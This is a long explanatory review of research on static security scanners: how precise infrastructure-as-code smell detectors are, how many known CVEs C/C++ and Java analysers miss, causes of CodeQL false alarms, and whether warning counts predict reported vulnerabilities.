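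Each issue also listed about nine of the 298 warnings on average, and a maintainer could dismiss them all with a single reply of "All false positives", so the warnings drew far fewer than 298 separate opinions. The figure is decent evidence that some maintainers found SLIC's warnings mostly useless, but weak evidence of SLIC's precision in general.

It also conflicts with the 70% acceptance rate in the original study, where maintainers judged the same scanner's output. The studies covered different projects and probably worded the question differently. In both, only a minority of those asked responded, so neither percentage is conclusive.

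### A revised linter and its 83%

Reis and colleagues used the complaints to build a new linter, InfraSecure. It works on a syntax tree and looks for secrets only where the script assigns a string to a variable or attribute. It ignores known default account names and web addresses on a list of trusted sites that each company can edit, and it no longer flags "todo" as suspicious. Hard-coded usernames, which made up 48% of the "secrets" SLIC had found, have a separate rule that users can switch off. The team also added rules for weak passwords, lookalike web addresses and software versions with known vulnerabilities.

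An early version of InfraSecure raised precision from 64% to 76% on the proportional sample, as judged by the students. It removed 45 of 91 false alarms but also lost 12 of 159 correct warnings. This comparison is the fairest measure of the improvement because the warnings and the judges stayed the same.

The final version reached 83%, which Reis and colleagues present as a rise from 28%. But the judges and the sample had both changed. The new judges were 131 practitioners, all but 14 of them recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Like the students, they were outsiders to the projects. Each saw three warnings, with a description of the problem and the surrounding code. The new sample had equal numbers of warnings for each of nine rules.

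The practitioners confirmed 255 warnings, rejected 54 and were unsure about 34. The 83% figure leaves out the unsure answers, and counting them as unconfirmed gives 74%. The practitioners' feedback helped the team revise the linter between rounds, so the result was not an independent test of a finished tool.

Whether a warning counts as correct can depend heavily on who judges it, as the rule for unencrypted web addresses shows. Students judged about 30% of its warnings correct, maintainers 1% and practitioners 91%. The list of trusted sites probably explains part of the practitioners' figure. But someone who has just read that unencrypted traffic is dangerous also has little reason to reject a warning about an unencrypted address, while a maintainer may know that the address leads to a test server.

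When Reis and colleagues reported InfraSecure's warnings to active projects, two owners replied that the problems did not matter because their apps were not in production, a fact no scanner could have found in the scripts.

### Following a pattern to the server

Rahman and Parnin, in *Detecting and Characterizing Propagation of Security Weaknesses in Puppet-based Infrastructure Management*, replaced the question of whether a warning looks right with a more concrete one: does any resource use the flagged value? They start from two scripts in the same open-source repository, simplified here:

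```puppet
# Script 1
$real_password = htpasswd_sha1($password)
file_line { 'htpasswd':
  line => "${username}:${real_password}",
}

# Script 2
$sha1 = str_sha1($pw)
```

SLIC's rule matches both scripts, which use SHA-1 to turn a password into a fixed-length string called a hash. A system can store the hash instead of the password, but SHA-1 is quick to compute, so someone who steals the hash can test guesses fast. Script 1 writes the hash into a file that a web server uses to check logins. Script 2 computes a hash of a database administrator's password but never uses the hash.

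Their tool, TaintPup, uses Puppet's own parser to distinguish text from function calls and other values. It then applies SLIC's rules for six smells, leaving out suspicious comments. It also builds a graph of how values move through the script, and reports a smell only if an unbroken path leads from it to a resource's attribute. For example, it does not report an address starting with `http:` if the script overwrites that address before any resource uses it.

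To test TaintPup, a doctoral student spent 745 hours labelling 17,629 scripts from 336 repositories. A smell counted as a true positive only if a resource used it. On average, TaintPup's precision was 2.4 times SLIC's. In the GitHub scripts, the largest of the five groups, SLIC's precision was 26% and TaintPup's was 86%.

These averages weight every smell equally, even very rare ones. Pooling all the GitHub warnings gives SLIC a precision of about 53%, against about 95% for TaintPup. The labelling standard also favoured TaintPup, which the team built to find exactly what the student was labelling. Both tools had perfect recall, which is unusual and may mean that the student noticed few problems the shared rules could not match.

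Smells reached 4,457 of the 108,552 resources in the collection, or 4.1%. A single smell reached 35 resources. On GitHub, 69% of the hard-coded secrets reached resources for servers that automatically build and test software. An attacker who breaks into such a server might be able to tamper with the programs it builds.

Propagation shows that a pattern takes effect, but an attacker may have no use for it. Rahman and Parnin's examples of hard-coded secrets that reach a resource include the usernames "Icinga", under which a monitoring program posts to the workplace chat service Slack, and "root", the standard name of the administrator account on Linux. Reis and colleagues argue that a username without a password is no threat. To exploit the SHA-1 hash in the password file, an attacker would have to get hold of the file and then guess the password.

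The analysis is also limited to the script. In two more of the examples, an empty password is a setting's default, which applies only if the company using the script does not supply its own. Reis and colleagues heard the same objection from engineers, who said scripts often start with an empty password and fill it in later. Nobody in these studies checked which value running servers had received.

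Rahman and Parnin sought practitioners' views by submitting fixes for 100 smells, but they got only one response. They also invited 100 developers to interviews and spoke to five after a demonstration of the tool. All five called it useful, but this is weak evidence because so few of those invited took part.

Tracing values can reveal problems as well as rule them out. Opdebeeck, Zerouali and De Roover built a data-flow scanner for Ansible and ran it on more than 15,000 scripts in *Control and Data Flow in Security Smell Detection for Infrastructure as Code*. In over 55% of the smells it found, the insecure value passed through at least one variable or expression before a task used it. Over 32% of the smells could be found only by analysing the whole project, for instance because one file set a password and another used it.

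### Whose labels count as the truth

GLITCH and IntelliSA, two newer scanners for these scripts, were tested on the same set of 241 hand-labeled scripts. Saavedra and Ferreira built GLITCH, which translates Ansible, Chef and Puppet scripts into one format so that a single set of rules can check them all, and had the 241 scripts labeled to test it. Three raters read each script without seeing any scanner's output, and a smell counted if at least two raters marked the same kind of smell on the same line.

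At least two of the three raters agreed on 94% to 99% of the lines that anyone had marked, depending on the language. This includes lines where the two who agreed had both seen nothing wrong. All three agreed on only 13% to 20% of the lines.

In *Do Experts Agree About Smelly Infrastructure?*, Masoumzadeh, Saavedra and colleagues (2025) re-examined the individual votes. Among the smells in the final set, 46.3% had one dissenting rater, compared with 1.6% for code smells in ordinary programs. No single rater accounted for the disagreement. Administrator defaults, empty passwords and hard-coded secrets were especially open to interpretation. At least one rater had also seen some kind of problem on the line in 46.4% of GLITCH's "false alarms", so some of these may be real problems.

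SLIC's results under different standards show what this does to a precision figure:

| Test of SLIC | What counted as correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | Match with a labelled set | 99% |
| Reis and colleagues, proportional sample | Two students' judgement | 64% |
| Reis and colleagues, even sample | Two students' judgement | 55% |
| Reis and colleagues, issues filed | Maintainers' replies | 28% |
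| Saavedra and Ferreira, 80 scripts | Majority of three raters, averaged over categories | 60% |
| Mei and Fu, the same 80 scripts | Majority of three raters, all warnings pooled | 28% |
| Rahman and Parnin, 100 scripts from SLIC's original collection | A resource uses the value, averaged over smells | 32% |

Two rows use the same scanner, scripts and labels, yet one figure is more than twice the other. Saavedra and Ferreira averaged over categories and counted clean scripts as a category, while Mei and Fu left clean scripts out and counted every warning equally. The scripts in the last row came from the collection that SLIC's developers had studied, so unfamiliar projects can't be the only reason for the drop from 99%.

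### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

IntelliSA, Mei and Fu's scanner, keeps GLITCH's rules and adds a small language model to discard false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, labelled GLITCH's warnings as right or wrong, and the small model learned to reproduce those labels. It screens warnings for only four smells for which the rules had been imprecise, including hard-coded secrets and unencrypted addresses.

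Mei and Fu tested it on the 241 labelled scripts:

| Language | GLITCH: precision / recall | IntelliSA: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Puppet | 42% / 94% | 85% / 85% |
| Ansible | 74% / 98% | 95% / 82% |
| Chef | 60% / 73% | 88% / 68% |

These percentages mean that the filter removed about 128 of GLITCH's 150 false alarms and 18 of the 180 real smells it had found. For most reviewers, avoiding that many false alarms would be worth missing those 18 smells. But IntelliSA found only 51% of the labelled hard-coded secrets, and a real password in a script is among the more dangerous smells. The small model's only input is the flagged line, which doesn't show whether a resource uses the value. The labels are also the ones Masoumzadeh and colleagues examined, so a precision of 85% means agreement with a majority of three raters, who often disagreed among themselves.

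Language models can also look for smells directly. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested two models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 430 Ansible and Puppet scripts. Two reviewers had found smells in 341 of the scripts and none in the other 89. When asked only to analyse the code from a security perspective, GPT-4o found 42% of the smells and Gemini found 51%. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4o found 88% of the smells in Ansible scripts and 94% in Puppet scripts, while Gemini found 59% and 81%. The same models did badly at writing secure scripts.

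The models were instructed to check comments too, and about two fifths of the additional smells that GPT-4o found were suspicious comments. Its recall for suspicious comments in Ansible scripts rose from 12% to 98%. The model had probably learned that the reviewers counted a note such as "TODO" as a smell, rather than become much better at spotting danger. The maintainers who answered Reis and colleagues confirmed only 3 of 18 warnings about suspicious comments.

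## How well do static analysers find vulnerabilities that are known to exist?

Static analysers miss most of the known vulnerabilities in real software. In a test of six scanners on C and C++ programs, the best missed 47% of the known vulnerabilities under the most lenient scoring and 80% under the strictest. In a test of seven Java scanners, the best missed 87%. Some of the same scanners do very well on small programs written to test them.

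### Scanning code from before the fix

Measuring recall requires a list of real flaws, and the public CVE list supplies one. Researchers pick a disclosed vulnerability, find the change that fixed it, and run the scanner on the version of the program from just before that change. The fix shows where the flaw was, so a warning there counts as a hit. Some researchers also scan the fixed version, because if the same warning still appears, something other than the flaw may have triggered it.

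It is not always obvious which line of code contains a flaw. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) gives an example from Libxml2, a library for reading XML files. One of its functions calculates how much memory a piece of text needs. If the calculation overflows, the function reserves too little memory and later writes past the end of it. None of the six scanners flagged the faulty calculation, but three flagged lines further down, where the damage could occur. The researchers therefore counted a flaw as found if the warning was anywhere in the right function. In all but five of the 111 flaws they could check, the mistake and its effect were in the same function.

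This scoring is generous. Two of the scanners warned of a different problem in the Libxml2 function, which is that it never releases some of its memory. Lipp and colleagues sort flaws into five broad classes, and both problems belong to the same class, so these warnings would count as hits even when the scoring requires the right class.

The CVE list is also biased against scanners. If a project already runs a scanner and fixes what it reports, those flaws never become CVEs, so the list over-represents flaws that scanners miss. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of open-source projects used at least one static analyser. Recall on CVEs therefore probably understates how much scanners catch during development. Scanners do catch some flaws. *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* (2023), for example, reports the results of running CodeQL, GitHub's data-flow scanner, on open-source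 software for embedded devices.

### Six scanners on C and C++ programs

Lipp and colleagues tested five free scanners and an unnamed commercial one on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. They took 111 of the vulnerabilities from Magma, whose makers put old flaws back into newer versions of programs. The other 81 were in old versions. The scanners did about equally well on both kinds.

Some vulnerabilities affect several functions, so the researchers scored the tools in four ways. The commercial scanner came first in all of them, with these shares of vulnerabilities found:

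| | At least one affected function flagged | Every affected function flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning counts | 53% | 36% |
| Only a warning of the right class counts | 30% | 20% |

Combining several scanners raised the lowest figure to 31% and the highest to 70%, but together they flagged another 15% of the programs' functions.

Some of these hits are luck, because a tool that flags enough code will flag some vulnerable functions by accident. The paper's comparisons between tools imply that the commercial scanner flagged roughly 15% of all functions and the best combination roughly 30%. Under the most lenient scoring, that gives a lift of

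53% ÷ 15% ≈ 3.5 for the single scanner, and 70% ÷ 30% ≈ 2.3 for the combination.

Adding scanners found more flaws but lowered the share of flagged functions that were vulnerable. Only 223 of the 55,203 functions (0.4%) had a known vulnerability, so even when flagged functions were 3.5 times as likely as the average function to have one (a lift of 3.5), little more than 1% of them did.

Flawfinder, which mostly looks for calls to functions known to be risky, found about as many vulnerabilities as CodeQL when flagging one affected function counted as finding the vulnerability. It also flagged far fewer functions. Lipp and colleagues conclude that analysing a program's meaning does not always work better than matching its text. But CodeQL ran for more than two weeks on one group of programs without producing results, and the researchers counted all 59 vulnerabilities in that group, nearly a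 third of the total, as misses. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to which technique is better.

### Seven scanners on Java programs

*Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested seven free scanners on 165 CVEs in Java software, using a vulnerable and a fixed version for each. It also tested them on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small test cases, of which 1,415 contain a real vulnerability and the rest are harmless lookalikes.

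For the OWASP Benchmark, they reported a score called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The middle columns of the table show how many of the 165 CVEs each scanner found, first by a loose standard and then by a strict one. Functions in Java are called methods.

| Scanner | F1 on the OWASP Benchmark | Any warning in a vulnerable file | Right kind of warning in a vulnerable method | Of those, still reported after the fix |
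|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 83% | 34 | 17 | 16 |
| Semgrep | 80% | 60 | 9 | 4 |
| CodeQL | 49% | 24 | 11 | 5 |
| Horusec | 30% | 57 | 21 | 6 |
| SonarQube | 27% | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Insider | 14% | 29 | 4 | 4 |

By the strict standard, Horusec found the most CVEs, 12.7%, and all seven analysers together found 48, or 29.1%. Semgrep's recall is 36% if any warning in the file counts as a detection, and 5% if it doesn't.

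The benchmark was nearly useless for choosing a scanner. Contrast had the best score but found only one real vulnerability, while Horusec, whose rules are text patterns, scored 30% and found the most. F1 is also easy to inflate when about half the cases are vulnerable. A tool that flagged every case would have 100% recall, 52% precision and an F1 of 68%, which is higher than four of the seven scanners scored.

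Recall depends a lot on which flaws researchers collect. Here, one library, Jackson-databind, which converts data into program objects, accounts for 38 of the 165 CVEs. All 38 are of the same kind, and no scanner found any of them. Without that library, the seven scanners together would have found 48 of 127 CVEs, or 38% instead of 29%.

Few of the vulnerabilities were missed because the scanners lacked a rule for them. Li and colleagues attribute at most 8.5% of the 117 CVEs that every scanner missed to this cause, and judge another 14.5% hard for any static analyser to find. In the remaining cases, at least 77%, the scanners had a relevant rule, but it did not match the code. CodeQL had about five times as many rules as Horusec but found half as many vulnerabilities.

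### Why synthetic tests are easier

Li and colleagues compare two examples of path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. In the OWASP test case, the program reads a value from a cookie, adds it to a folder name and opens the resulting file, all within a few lines. In the real case, CVE-2018-9159, one method receives a path, cleans it and stores it in an object, and a different method later uses the stored path to find a file. To detect this flaw, a scanner has to connect the two methods through the stored value and determine that the cleaning was inadequate. CodeQL and SpotBugs found every path traversal flaw in the synthetic set, but only 16.7% of the real ones.

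Scanners for other languages can also do well on simple examples and poorly elsewhere. Lipp and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Infer, a scanner from Meta, found an average of 79% of the flaws across four types in the Juliet Test Suite, a large set of small example programs. When Lipp and colleagues tested scanners on real programs, Infer was among the three weakest. In *A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024), three scanners reached 100% recall on a set of simple patterns, but many fell short of expectations overall.

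Synthetic flaws are often small changes to a single instruction, with little surrounding code to complicate the analysis. Developers can also tune a scanner to a public test whose answers they know.

Simple tests are still useful for finding a tool's basic faults, though passing them is little evidence that a tool will work well on real programs. *Testing Static Analysis Tools* describes an early scanner, BOON, that could not distinguish a safe use of a text-copying function from an unsafe one even in the simplest case.

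The research literature contains few better tests. Hermann and colleagues surveyed 246 analysers and counted 258 benchmarks. The largest group, 125, were custom sets that the tools' own developers had put together, often with fewer than 25 projects. Custom sets are slightly under half of the benchmarks, although Hermann and colleagues conclude that researchers evaluated nearly all analysers this way. Another 86 benchmarks were reused from earlier work, most often from the collection that includes Juliet.

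In the survey, 11.8% of papers reported an exploitable vulnerability. This is weak evidence about the tools in the other papers, because a tool tested only on example programs could not have found such a flaw in real software. A larger share of papers, 18.3%, reported vulnerabilities that developers confirmed or that received a CVE.

### Fixed code gets as many warnings as vulnerable code

If a scanner's warnings are about the vulnerability, fixing it should make them rarer. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) checked this on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2025, half vulnerable and half fixed. A snapshot counted as flagged if the scanner gave at least one relevant warning in the files that the fix changed.

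| Scanner and year of release | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

CodeQL's F1 rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.29 in 2026 because newer releases flagged more snapshots, both with and without the vulnerability. Only the 2024 release of Infer clearly separated the two, and its 2026 release no longer did.

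A meaningless warning can count as a success, as happened with HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. The 2024 release of CodeQL flagged a line that compares two numbers in a vulnerable version, and Tang and colleagues counted this as a detection. CodeQL flagged the same line in the fixed version. The developers had left that line unchanged and fixed the vulnerability by rejecting requests with a certain empty header.

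The comparison is harsh because fixing a vulnerability usually leaves most of a file's code unchanged, including unrelated code that triggers warnings. The near-equal percentages are good evidence that most of the warnings were not about the flaw that developers fixed. But they don't show whether vulnerable files have more warnings than ordinary files, which is what matters to someone using warnings to choose which files to review.

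Tang and colleagues also found that scans can fail unnoticed. Every Semgrep run reported success, but in 79% of cases there were parsing problems or timeouts in the logs. A file with no warnings may therefore not have been fully scanned.

A given release of a scanner can also be less accurate on newer code. The 2021 release of CodeQL had an F1 of about 0.16 to 0.20 on code from before 2021 and about 0.02 on code from 2024. Part of that drop could be due to a different mix of projects. In a comparison of the same projects across years, the 2024 release of CodeQL did worse on average on newer code but two of the Infer releases did better, so no single rate of decline applies to all scanners.

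### What makes CodeQL raise false alarms

*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee, 2026) ran CodeQL on vulnerable Java projects covering 167 CVEs. It focused on the ten queries (CodeQL's name for rules) that produced the most false alarms, 19,456 in all. One query, which looks for user input that ends up in a log file, produced 60% of them. The ten queries found seven of the 81 vulnerabilities they were relevant to, a recall of 8.6%. That figure applies only to these unusually noisy queries, not to CodeQL as a whole.

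The researchers then read 500 false alarms, 50 from each query, and sorted them by cause:

- **A check that CodeQL missed (36.6%).** In Apache Jena, a web request can name a dataset to delete, but the program first looks the name up in its register of datasets.
- **Code that attackers cannot reach (29.4%).** This includes tests, set-up scripts and an offline evaluation tool in Apache Tika.
- **A trusted person or restricted output (27.6%).** In Apache Kylin, a request influences a file name, but only administrators can make that request.
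- **Locks that the program does release (5.0%).** CodeQL did not follow the clean-up code correctly.
- **A harmless destination (1.4%).** For example, data went to an internal stream instead of a web page.

CodeQL often traced the flow of data correctly. In the Kylin case, the value does travel from the request to the file name, and whether the alert is a false alarm depends on how far the company trusts its administrators. An attacker who had stolen an administrator's password might be able to exploit the flaw.

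Sajadi and colleagues rewrote the queries to ignore these patterns, which removed 409 of the 500 false alarms (82%). But the new queries removed only 15.8% of a wider set of 20,000 results. Many of the added conditions list specific methods the researchers had read, so they don't match similar code elsewhere. The condition for administrators and other authorised users removed 88% of its target cases in the sample, but 2.7% of the results it applied to in the wider set.

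The new queries kept 49 of 56 true positives, which the paper reports as 7 of 8. Those 56 results came from just seven vulnerabilities, and one query, for file paths, produced 53 of the results from five vulnerabilities. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often such changes would hide a real vulnerability.

Many patterns were specific to one project, so the researchers tried having AI agents adapt the queries. They gave 50 new false alarms to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, running models that newer ones have since replaced. The agents had to make the query recognise the harmless pattern and could not just exclude the flagged line. Each agent succeeded 14 times when working from scratch. Codex succeeded 28 times and Claude Code 31 when they had the researchers' rewritten queries as templates.

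The templates helped mostly with CodeQL's unusual query language. They raised the number of queries that compiled from 15 to 45 for Codex and from 18 to 46 for Claude Code. A query counted as successful if it compiled and removed the false alarm, so a successful query could also hide real vulnerabilities. Still, this method produces a query that people can inspect and reuse, unlike having a language model judge warnings one by one.

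### Flaws with a visible pattern and flaws without one

Scanners are well suited to finding injection flaws because the outside value, the dangerous operation and the route between them are all in the code. Weak cryptography is often even easier to spot, since the outdated algorithm's name usually appears in the program. In the tests by Li and colleagues, scanners did particularly well on synthetic cases of weak cryptography and predictable random numbers. They also found all four high-severity injection flaws among the real CVEs.

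A missing permission check is different. Here are two made-up functions from a web shop:

```python
def show_product(request, product_id):
    return db.products.get(product_id)

def show_invoice(request, invoice_id):
    return db.invoices.get(invoice_id)
```

The first function is fine because anyone may look at a product. The second is a vulnerability if nothing else in the shop checks permissions, because any visitor can then read any customer's invoice. But the two functions have the same structure, and neither contains a dangerous operation. A scanner can detect the missing permission check only if its rules specify that invoices are private.

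Flaws in business logic are even harder to find. A shop might accept the same discount code twice, or refund an order that the customer never paid for. Each line of code may do what the programmer intended, and the behaviour is a fault only because it breaks the company's rules, which may not appear in the code.

Scanners can help if someone supplies the rule, for instance that every function that reads invoices must first call a certain permission check. Hermann and colleagues found that 24 of the papers in their survey discussed access control, and that tools for this problem often look for a check before a sensitive operation. But researchers have concentrated on familiar problems such as injection and memory errors, and have given little attention to insecure design. The average analyser covers fewer than three kinds of weakness.

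The Java results are consistent with this pattern, although the numbers are small. The seven scanners together found 14 of about 30 input-handling flaws and 3 of 14 access-control flaws. Li and colleagues also consider it hard to detect flaws that let an attacker exhaust a system's memory or processing time, because the scanner would have to work out how large a number can become as the program loops.

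CodeQL has a query for one kind of access problem, in which a user's input controls a security check. Sajadi and colleagues read 50 of the query's false alarms. In 48, the input mainly affected which part of the program handled the request, and they found no security decision that the user could bypass.

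## Does a project with more warnings go on to have more reported vulnerabilities?

A project with more warnings may go on to have more reported vulnerabilities, but the evidence is limited. In a study of four widely used programs, when a new release had more warnings than the one before, people tended to discover vulnerabilities in it faster, though the link was only moderate. Warning counts are much less useful for comparing different projects, partly because the number of reported vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look for them. In 2026, people using AI tools looked so much harder that the number of new CVEs more than doubled.

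### Four programs, release by release

Edwards and Chen (2012) came closest to testing the claim directly. They ran a static analyser over past releases of the mail servers Sendmail and Postfix, the web server Apache httpd, and the encryption library OpenSSL. They also measured how quickly CVE entries appeared for each release, and treated this as the rate at which people discovered exploitable bugs.

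They also found that when the number of warnings rose from one release to the next, the rate of vulnerability discovery tended to rise too. The same was true of warning density. Both correlations were statistically significant and moderate in strength. Researchers often use "moderate" for a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5. On that scale, changes in warnings would account for between 9% and 25% of the variation in the discovery rate (the square of the correlation).

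The result for density is the more persuasive of the two, since density does not rise merely because a program gets longer.

When Edwards and Chen compared the absolute values instead of the changes, the correlation was weak. They concluded that comparing different programs by the number or density of their warnings is generally unsafe. They attributed the strength of the correlation partly to other factors, such as how many security analysts were investigating the software.

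Edwards and Chen scanned old releases in retrospect, so although the code predates the reports of its flaws, the scanner's rules may not. Scanner makers add rules as they learn about new kinds of mistake, and some of the rules may exist because of flaws already found in programs like these. Scanning each release on the day it came out, with the tools of that day, might have shown a weaker link. A correlation between changes in warnings and changes in CVEs also doesn't establish that warnings can forecast CVEs. For that, they would have to predict CVEs better than the program's own CVE record does.

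Someone who knew only a program's age could make a reasonable guess about whether its CVE count will rise or fall, without scanning the code. *Dismal Code* (Mitropoulos, Karakoidas and colleagues, 2013) summarises another of Edwards and Chen's findings, that the rate of discovery begins to drop three to five years after a program's first release. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) studied 22 years of vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD and nine years in the browser Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

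### Fourteen web applications compared with one another

In *Security of Open Source Web Applications* (2009), Walden, Doyle and colleagues examined 14 PHP programs, including WordPress and MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. They used Fortify, a commercial static analyser, to scan one version of each program from every week between the summers of 2006 and 2008. They counted reported vulnerabilities in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes most of its entries from the CVE list.

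A project's warning density did not correlate with its number of vulnerabilities in the database, but its popularity did. The correlation between a project's rank on the software directory freshmeat.net and its rank by reported vulnerabilities was 0.53. Walden and colleagues suggest that attackers may put more effort into widely used software, or that researchers may prefer to study well-known programs.

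Neither result is as firm as it looks, because 14 projects are very few. For *n* projects, a correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds roughly

*t* ÷ √(*n* − 2 + *t*²),

where *t* is about 2.18 for a sample of this size. That gives 0.53, so the result for popularity only just reached the threshold. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.83. If warning density had a true correlation of 0.4 with reported vulnerabilities, a study of this size would have detected it only about three times in ten. The missing correlation is therefore weak evidence that no relationship exists.

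The comparison also matched a rate, warnings per thousand lines of code, with a total, the number of reported vulnerabilities. The smallest program had under 6,000 lines and the largest nearly 400,000. At five warnings per thousand lines, the smallest would have about 30 warnings and the largest about 2,000. The largest would probably also have many more reported vulnerabilities, despite having the same warning density.

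Walden and colleagues give several reasons why the database undercounts vulnerabilities. Some flaws stay undiscovered, and some reports never reach the database. The CVE rules of the time also required flaws of the same type in the same version to be merged into one entry, so a program that failed to sanitize user input in 50 places could get a single entry, just like one that failed to in two. The scanner reported about ten times as many problems as the database held for these programs. If the team's small check is a guide, false alarms explain only a little of that gap, since 54 of the 298 warnings checked in two of the projects (18%) were wrong.

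These results are consistent with those of Edwards and Chen, who also found that absolute values were a poor way to compare programs. Walden and colleagues did not report whether a project whose density rose later had more reported vulnerabilities.

### A later article with a strong correlation

*Open Source Web Application Security* (Alenezi and Javed, 2016) cites Walden and Doyle's 2012 article on SAVI, the "static-analysis vulnerability indicator", as showing that Fortify's warnings are strongly correlated with vulnerabilities in the NVD. That appears to reverse what Walden and Doyle had found in 2009 with the same brand of scanner and the same database.

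At least two differences could produce such a reversal. First, the version of the Fortify scanner in the 2009 study could recognise 13 types of flaw in PHP code, while the version Doyle and Walden had adopted by 2011 could recognise 73. Second, a study can compare either the total numbers of warnings and vulnerabilities or their densities. Totals are more likely to correlate, because large programs tend to have more of both. Alenezi and Javed write only of "warnings", which could mean the total or the density.

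Larger programs do not always have more warnings. When Alenezi and Javed scanned seven Java programs themselves, JFinal, with about 2,400 lines of code, had the most security warnings, more even than the search engine Elasticsearch, with 616,000 lines. They did not compare the warnings with reported vulnerabilities.

Even a strong correlation between programs would not tell a project's developers what to expect if their own warnings rose.

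### A correlation that shared libraries could explain

*Software Reuse Cuts Both Ways* (Gkortzis, Feitosa and Spinellis, 2021) is a much larger study with a different weakness. It examined 1,244 open-source Java projects as they stood in July 2019, using SpotBugs and its security plug-in to count security warnings, and a second tool to count publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in each project's dependencies (the ready-made libraries it relies on). It reports a "medium" correlation between the two counts, without giving a figure, and concludes that many warnings indicate a higher risk of exploitable vulnerabilities.

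All of the disclosed vulnerabilities were in libraries rather than in code written by the projects' own developers. About 74% of the warnings were in library code too. A developer who adds a library therefore adds both its warnings and its disclosed vulnerabilities to the project.

That alone could produce the correlation. The number of libraries in a project had a correlation of about 0.77 with its warnings and 0.62 with its disclosed vulnerabilities, if one reads the paper's regression results as correlations. If two measures have nothing in common except a linear relationship with a third, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the third:

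0.77 × 0.62 ≈ 0.48.

On the usual scale, 0.48 is a medium correlation. So the result is about what one would expect if warnings gave no information about vulnerabilities beyond the number of libraries a project uses, and counting libraries is easier than running a scanner.

Gkortzis and colleagues had counts of warnings and disclosed vulnerabilities for more than 11,000 libraries. They related each count to the library's popularity, although comparing the two counts across libraries would have addressed the question more directly. They found no evidence that libraries used by more projects had more disclosed vulnerabilities, which seems to conflict with the result for PHP programs. But at least half of the libraries appeared in only one of the projects, so the number of projects using a library was a crude measure of how well known it was.

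The study is also a snapshot of a single date, so it could not have shown that warnings came first.

### Why comparing projects misleads

A project with more warnings may not have more reported vulnerabilities, even if warnings predict flaws perfectly, because researchers study some projects more closely than others. Suppose a mail server and a photo gallery each have exactly one exploitable flaw for every 20 warnings. Researchers find 80% of the flaws in the mail server, which thousands of companies use, but only 10% of those in the gallery, which hardly anyone studies.

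| Program and release | Warnings | Flaws | Share of flaws found | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server, first release | 200 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Mail server, second release | 300 | 15 | 80% | 12 |
| Photo gallery, first release | 600 | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Photo gallery, second release | 400 | 20 | 10% | 2 |

Within each program, warnings and CVEs changed together between the two releases. The mail server's both rose by 50%, and the gallery's both fell by a third. But in both releases, the gallery has more warnings and more flaws than the mail server and far fewer CVEs, so someone who only compared the two programs would wrongly conclude that warnings are useless, or even a sign of safety.

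The arithmetic is simple. If *w* is the number of warnings, *f* the number of flaws per warning and *s* the share of flaws that people find, then

CVEs = *w* × *f* × *s*.

All three can differ between programs. If *f* and *s* stay the same between two releases of one program, they cancel out, and the ratio of CVEs between the releases equals the ratio of warnings. This may be why Edwards and Chen found a stronger link between changes than between absolute values.

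The example assumes that *f* is constant, which a study has to test. It also assumes that *s* is constant. Suppose the gallery becomes popular between its two releases, and researchers now find 40% of its flaws instead of 10%. Its warnings still fall from 600 to 400, but its CVEs rise from 3 to 8. Following one program over time removes differences in scrutiny between programs, but not changes in scrutiny within one.

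### Problems with following one project

Comparing a project with its own past also requires a stable way of counting warnings. Doyle and Walden, in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security*, returned to the same 14 programs with the newer version of Fortify and extended the period to 2010. For 2006 to 2008, which both studies cover, the two versions gave these totals:

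| Version of Fortify | Warnings, 2006 | Warnings, 2008 | Density, 2006 | Density, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 13 types of flaw in PHP | 7,750 | 4,628 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| Newer, 73 types of flaw in PHP | 19,253 | 24,529 | 28.1 | 28.4 |

Warnings fell by 40% with the older version of the scanner but rose by 27% with the newer one, in the same programs over the same two years. Doyle and Walden report that both versions showed the same trends, which may be true of most individual projects but is not true of the totals. The densities are less comparable because the second study also counted lines differently, and two of the projects had more code in their histories after moving to a new storage system. Still, an analyst who wanted to know whether these programs had become safer would have got a different answer depending on the version of the scanner.

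A single type of change can also dominate the warning count. As developers adapted phpMyAdmin and Photo Organizer for other languages, thousands of warnings appeared or disappeared within a week or two. Most of the warnings in these programs were about cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser. Without these two programs, the density for 2006 was 11.1 instead of 28.1.

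Small samples make it easy to find predictors that do not hold up in later data. In the first study, offering public security resources, such as an address for reporting flaws, had a correlation of 0.67 with improvement in a project's warning density. With the newer scanner and four years of data, that correlation was 0.21 and no longer significant.

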